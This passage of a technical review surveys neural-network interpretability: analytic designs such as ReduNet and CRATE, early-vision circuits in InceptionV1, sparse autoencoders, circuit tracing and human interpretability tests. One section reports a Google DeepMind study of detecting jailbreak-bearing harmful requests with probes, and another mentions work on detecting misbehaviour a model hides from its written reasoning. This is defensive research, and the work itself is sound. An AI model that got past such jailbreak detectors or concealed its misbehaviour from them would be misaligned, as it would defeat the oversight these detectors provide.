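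They also argue that language has something like scales, because grammar works over short spans and discourse over long ones. But the distance between related words depends on the sentence. In "the keys are here", the verb directly follows its subject, while in "the keys that the man left on the table are here", it comes eight words after "keys". A fixed wavelet combines tokens by distance, whereas attention can use the words themselves to find the subject.

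In a preliminary test, Salama and colleagues trained a small network that mixes each token with only one neighbour. It scored 80.2% on SST-2, slightly above the 79.7% of a BERT of the same size. On MNLI it scored 49.6%, compared with 54.4% for BERT and 46.8% for FNet. Salama and colleagues explain that individual words often reveal the sentiment of a review, while MNLI requires a model to relate two sentences. These networks had four layers and trained on a single graphics processor, so the result is weak evidence by itself. However, the original FNet shows the same pattern, scoring slightly above BERT on SST-2 and 12 points below it on MNLI.

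### ReduNet: layers from a statistical objective

Without geometry, a designer can still derive a network from a statistical goal. Yi Ma, one of PCANet's authors, has pursued this approach with several colleagues. Their network ReduNet, which Chan, Yu and You (2021), in *ReduNet*, developed with Ma and others, starts from the coding rate:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

The columns of Z are n feature vectors with d numbers each. The rate R(Z) estimates how many bits per vector are needed to record them with an error of about ε. ReduNet is designed to make the rate large for all the data together and small within each class, so that the classes spread apart while each one stays compact.

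Suppose two equally large classes contain two-dimensional vectors, and let ε = 0.5. If every vector in both classes is (1, 0), the rate is 1.58 bits both for all the data and within each class, so the difference is zero. If every vector in the second class is (0, 1) instead, the rate within each class is still 1.58 bits, but the rate for all the data rises to 2.32. The difference is now 0.74 bits, which rewards the separation.

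Each layer of ReduNet takes one step that increases this difference. The data determine the layer's matrices directly, so ReduNet can compute its weights from the first layer to the last without gradient training, as PCANet does. Gradient training can refine them afterwards. If the classification must also be unaffected by shifts, the matrices become convolutions.

### CRATE: the same idea with learned weights

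*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) applies this approach to transformers. Its network, CRATE, has layers designed to reduce

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z; U) − R(Z)

Z now contains the tokens of an image or text, and ‖Z‖₀ counts its nonzero entries. Rᶜ is the coding rate of the tokens relative to a set of learned subspaces U, which are lower-dimensional planes that the tokens should lie close to.

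*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) explains that each layer has two blocks. The first compresses the tokens towards the subspaces and works much like attention. The second takes a sparse-coding step, like the network from the section on fixed wavelets, and replaces the transformer's usual feed-forward layer.

Unlike ReduNet, CRATE learns its subspaces and dictionaries by gradient training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook on this approach, distinguishes "optimization" of the tokens in the forward pass from "learning" of the weights in the backward pass. CRATE's design therefore makes it interpretable only in the generic sense introduced in the section on trained wavelets.

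Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the layers don't all optimize exactly the same objective. Suppose each layer moves a number z halfway towards a target u, which reduces (z − u)². Starting from z = 0, a layer with u = 4 moves z to 2, and a second layer with u = −4 then moves it to −1. Each layer reduced its own objective, but z is now further from the first target than it was at the start.

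The 2023 paper reports strong results on ImageNet but doesn't try to match the best transformers, because it uses the most basic design choices. Its case for CRATE rests largely on the known purpose of each layer. An extended version, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), tests whether trained layers serve that purpose. It also uses post-hoc methods and finds much clearer meanings in CRATE's internal representations than in those of ordinary transformers. The need for these methods shows that, even in a white-box network, the objective alone explains little about what the representations mean.

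### Whether trained layers follow the objective

The evidence is mixed on whether CRATE's layers lower the objective they are designed to lower. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that every layer lowers the measures of compression and sparsity. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) measured the complete objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. Training gradually increased its value. The paper suggests that too much compression discards information the classifier needs, and that training counteracts this.

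The two findings can both be true. The complete objective subtracts R(Z), so it can rise while the compression and sparsity terms fall, if R(Z) falls faster. The experiments don't show whether this happened.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) found a similar drift when it compared CRATE with the language model GPT-2. After training on 1.6 billion tokens, CRATE's representations became sparser from layer to layer, as designed, while GPT-2 never showed this trend. The pattern in CRATE became less clear with further training. The paper suggests that CRATE may have overfitted to predicting the next token.

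## Explaining learned networks after training

Each layer of CRATE has a stated purpose, but researchers still needed post-hoc methods to interpret the network. The same methods work on ordinary learned networks. They have succeeded most clearly in the early layers of image classifiers, the layers that most analytic designs replace.

### Early vision in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network from 2014. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues catalogued the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers, counting each channel as one neuron. They looked at photographs that strongly activate each neuron, artificial images optimized to activate it, and the weights connecting it to neighbouring layers.

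Most first-layer neurons are colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which VOneNet also uses and which are closely related to Morlet wavelets. The learned Gabor filters match the formula only approximately, and they usually come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. The second layer is a 1×1 convolution, and some of its neurons add up both members of several pairs with similar orientations. These neurons respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark, and almost wherever it lies within a small area. The modulus in a scattering transform has much the same effect.

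The third layer combines these responses into short lines and tiny curves, the fourth adds larger curves, small circles and triangles, and the fifth detects boundaries between objects. The descriptions become less certain with depth, and many fifth-layer neurons respond to too many things to have a simple label. The team studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. In 2020 the team thought it understood about 80% of early vision, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons.

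The team studied the curve detectors most closely. According to *Curve Detectors* (2020), these neurons together cover every orientation, and each fires at only about 10% of positions in an image. Detecting curves in natural photographs was arguably still an unsolved problem in classical computer vision, so a designer could not have taken a formula for these neurons from a textbook.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out from the weights how the network detects curves by combining lines and edges detected in earlier layers. They used this account to set the weights of a small artificial network by hand. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the learned neurons do. This is much better evidence of understanding than a label, because a badly wrong account would have produced the wrong responses. However,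 the account covers only one family of neurons and doesn't show how a curve contributes to the answer "teapot".

### Turbulence networks and the frequencies their filters pass

A coarse simulation of the ocean or atmosphere leaves out the smallest eddies, but a convolutional network can estimate their effect on the larger flow. Pedram Hassanzadeh's group examined an 11-layer network of this kind in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2022). Each hidden layer has 64 channels and so 64 × 64 = 4,096 filters of 5 by 5 weights. The researchers could learn nothing from the weights themselves, so they took the Fourier transform of each filter to see which frequencies it lets through.

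The edge detector [1, −1] shows how this works. If the input is a wave of frequency ω and size 1, the output is a wave of size

|1 − e^(iω)| = 2 |sin(ω/2)|

This is 0 for a constant input (ω = 0) and 2 for the fastest possible alternation (ω = π), so the filter is high-pass. The filter [1, 1] gives 2|cos(ω/2)|, which is largest for a constant input, so it is low-pass. Subel and colleagues found that the learned filters were combinations of low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters. In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters in a nine-layer network for ocean turbulence, whether or not the flow in the training data had a preferred direction.

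These labels alone provide little information, because every filter passes some frequencies more than others. The retraining results provide more. Subel and colleagues took networks trained on one flow and adapted them to another by retraining a single layer with a tenth as much data. In all three cases, the second layer was the best to retrain, although the usual advice is to retrain the last layers. The new flows differed from the old ones at large scales, and retraining the second layer turned several almost inactive filters into low-pass filters, which capture large scales. Retraining the tenth layer produced no clear low-pass filters and worked less well.

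The Fourier analysis therefore explained why one way of adapting the network succeeded and another failed. Popular Science's *Engineers finally peeked inside a deep neural network* described the work as slightly opening the black box. Subel and colleagues write that the number of weights and the nonlinearities still make it hard to understand what the whole network has learned.

### What fixing the early layers still adds

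A scattering hybrid gives known meanings to the early layers, which people can already interpret fairly well in a learned network, and leaves the difficult layers unchanged. It therefore improves interpretability less than a comparison with a completely opaque network would suggest. It does save the work of cataloguing the early neurons, and replaces approximate descriptions such as "messy Gabor filter" with exact ones.

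No catalogue can provide the scattering transform's Lipschitz bound or the higher accuracy that fixed wavelets achieved in several comparisons with few training images.

### Whether people can predict what activates a unit

The catalogue depends on the judgement of specialists who had studied one network for years. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether other people can understand single units, and whether units in newer networks are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet to the much larger ConvNeXt-B and networks trained on 400 million captioned images.

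In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The experiment covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Artificial images optimized to activate the unit helped less. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly below GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Babaiee and colleagues showed that a few simple shapes describe nearly all the spatial filters in a related ConvNeXt. Yet ConvNeXt's channels were no easier for people to understand, probably because the mixing weights also determine what activates them.

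The 80% also exaggerates how well people understood the units. Participants could recognize what a unit responds to most, but they could not predict its ordinary behaviour. The two new images were the most extreme in all of ImageNet, and when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply. With artificial examples it fell almost to chance.

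In most of the networks, a layer's depth did not predict its score. This is consistent with the success with early vision, because the test measures only whether people can tell what activates a unit. Olah's team also explained how early neurons compute their responses, which is easier when only a few layers come before them. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers because a person can interpret those directly from their filters.

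### A flaw in the test and a newer one

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that participants could do well in this test without understanding a unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the original test, 83% to 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when 60.0% and 53.6% are used as the baselines instead of 50%.

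In their own test, participants see examples of what activates a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph, so there is no wrong answer to rule out. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible. Other participants describe the feature in words, and the researchers measure how similar their descriptions are. The results cover 377 participants. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which the next part explains.

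| Network | Training | Score for location | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

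The last four are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for many uses. All of them scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained with labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but they were worst at locating and describing its features.

Features were easier to understand when they were active in only a small part of the image. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and its features were much easier to understand than DINOv2's. A training objective may therefore make a network easier to interpret even if all its filters are learned.

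Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six networks are too few to show this. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant. All six correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so the data are consistent with a considerable tradeoff.

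### Sparse autoencoders

Some neurons have no single meaning. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents cats as (1, 0), cars as (0.6, 0.8) and trees as (0, 1). The first neuron responds to both cats and cars. If a photograph gives the activations (3, 4), the pair is five times the direction for cars, though neither neuron alone shows what the photograph contains.

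Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of them and describes a layer's activations with a sparse code, much as the sparse-coding network from the section on fixed wavelets does with scattering coefficients. In that network, the classifier takes the code as input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes a network that is already trained.

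Gorton (2024) applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 and found previously unidentified early vision features. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features, including curve detectors that no single neuron represents.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders with random ones

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as is realistic, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were the most common ones.

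The team then tested sparse autoencoders on language models, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

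RandNet had shown the same problem in PCANet, where random filters classified digits as well as meaningful filters did. However, the partly random autoencoders could still learn, because in one version each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, and a turn of that size can encode a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The results show that these four measures are not enough to establish that a sparse autoencoder has found real concepts, though it may have found some.

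Measures for image models have a similar problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches and the strength of a feature's response to each patch, then asked it to name the concept. A language model then used that name to predict the feature's responses to other patches, and better predictions gave the feature a higher score. The team checked the score in a study with human participants. It did not correlate with the established measures, nor did those measures correlate with one another.

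### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a practical test of detecting harmful user requests to a language model. Some requests contained a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training. The final test used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The team had hoped that a detector built on a few meaningful features would handle these better than an ordinary one, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

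The ordinary detector, a linear probe on the model's activations, was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the sparse autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on activations reconstructed from the full sparse code also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the sparse autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

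The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless. The autoencoders had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

*Position* (2025) replies that these tests all begin with a known concept, such as harmful intent, for which researchers can collect labelled examples. It argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected predictor of illness in medical data. Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, likewise calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. The formatting example fits this argument,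 but a search for unknown concepts is harder to evaluate because there is no list of correct answers, and Korznikov and colleagues' results show how easily a nearly random set of features can look meaningful.

### Tracing single answers

Circuit tracing comes closest to passing the third test, which is to explain a single decision. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes the method for language models. Researchers first train a more interpretable component, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the layers that process each token separately. They substitute it for those layers to make a replacement model, then graph which features activated which others in producing the answer to a particular prompt.

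In Anthropic's best-known example, from a companion study of the same year, a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This experiment matters more than the graph because it tests the explanation on the original model. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The early graphs also left out how attention determines where information moves.

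Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and that much more of its processing is automatic.

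But both companies have moved away from trying to explain a whole network. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems. Both tasks concern particular decisions, and partial explanations can help with them.

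### Whether neurons were readable all along

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1 and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for its confusing neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata attributes the original confusion to faults in the architecture and to weak tools, and now considers most neurons readable in models with up to trillions of weights.

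If this is right, the case for analytic components is weaker, since people could read the late layers of a learned network as well as the early ones. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, which other researchers have both praised and doubted. It is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer architectures were no easier than GoogLeNet for ordinary participants to interpret. A specialist with better tools may see what those participants missed, but a person can also give a neuron a convincing label after seeing only its strongest responses. The harder version of the human test would show whether the label predicts the neuron's other responses.

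### Rudin's argument

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued for using inherently interpretable models in decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Part of her argument is that an explanation of an opaque model, being a simpler model of it, can't be completely faithful. An explanation that agreed with the opaque model in every case could replace it, but one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

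Rudin also points out that an explanation can leave out important information. Heat maps, for instance, mark the pixels that most affected a score. Like E-PixelHop's maps of dogs, they show where the evidence is but don't explain it. For one photograph of a husky, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Later results support the concern about faithfulness. In Google DeepMind's test, the reconstructed activations had lost information that the model contained, and Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident about the features they understood worst. One reply is that researchers can test an explanation by intervening in the original network, as Anthropic did with Texas and California. Another, from Smith and colleagues, is that an approximate account may be good enough for finding a fault. Both replies are more useful to engineers investigating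 a model than to a defendant or patient who has to rely on one explanation.

Rudin's other premise is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black-box models. The best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. In Rudin's main example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use.

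The premise fails for photographs of objects, where a single pixel means almost nothing. The most readable design in the earlier sections, fixed wavelets with a nearly linear classifier, reaches at most 27% on ImageNet, far below ResNet-18. ConvNeXt with eight formulas nearly matches its learned version, but it needs millions of learned mixing weights that nobody can read. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. These classifiers lose little accuracy when identifying bird species, but an ordinary learned network still determines which parts count as similar.

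Analytic components come closer to matching learned networks when a task has simple statistics. Averaged scattering coefficients matched a learned network in cosmology, and for galaxy mergers the readable linear classifier was about four points less accurate than the learned one. An astronomer might accept that loss to get weights they can inspect.

### What each approach costs

Most of the drawbacks of analytic components arise before and during training. The designer has less freedom, which may reduce accuracy or require larger mixing matrices, as in the networks with fixed wavelets in every layer. In return, the components need to be analyzed mathematically only once. The proof that the scattering transform never increases distances applies to every network that contains the transform, and nobody has to inspect the wavelets again after training on new data.

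Post-hoc methods do not change the network's accuracy, but researchers must repeat the work for each model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train a sparse autoencoder for a single layer of a small language model. Covering all 26 layers would take about 312 hours, which is little compared with training a large model. Even a modified version of the same model can require new work. Smith and colleagues had to adapt existing sparse autoencoders to conversations because they had been trained on other text.

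Checking the results can cost more than producing them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that using people to test every unit in GoogLeNet, which has only 6.8 million weights, would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with an automatic measure. They note that researchers can optimize whatever they can measure at scale, so researchers could in principle train a network to be interpretable as well as accurate. The network might then learn to satisfy the measure without becoming easier to understand, so people would still have to test the result.
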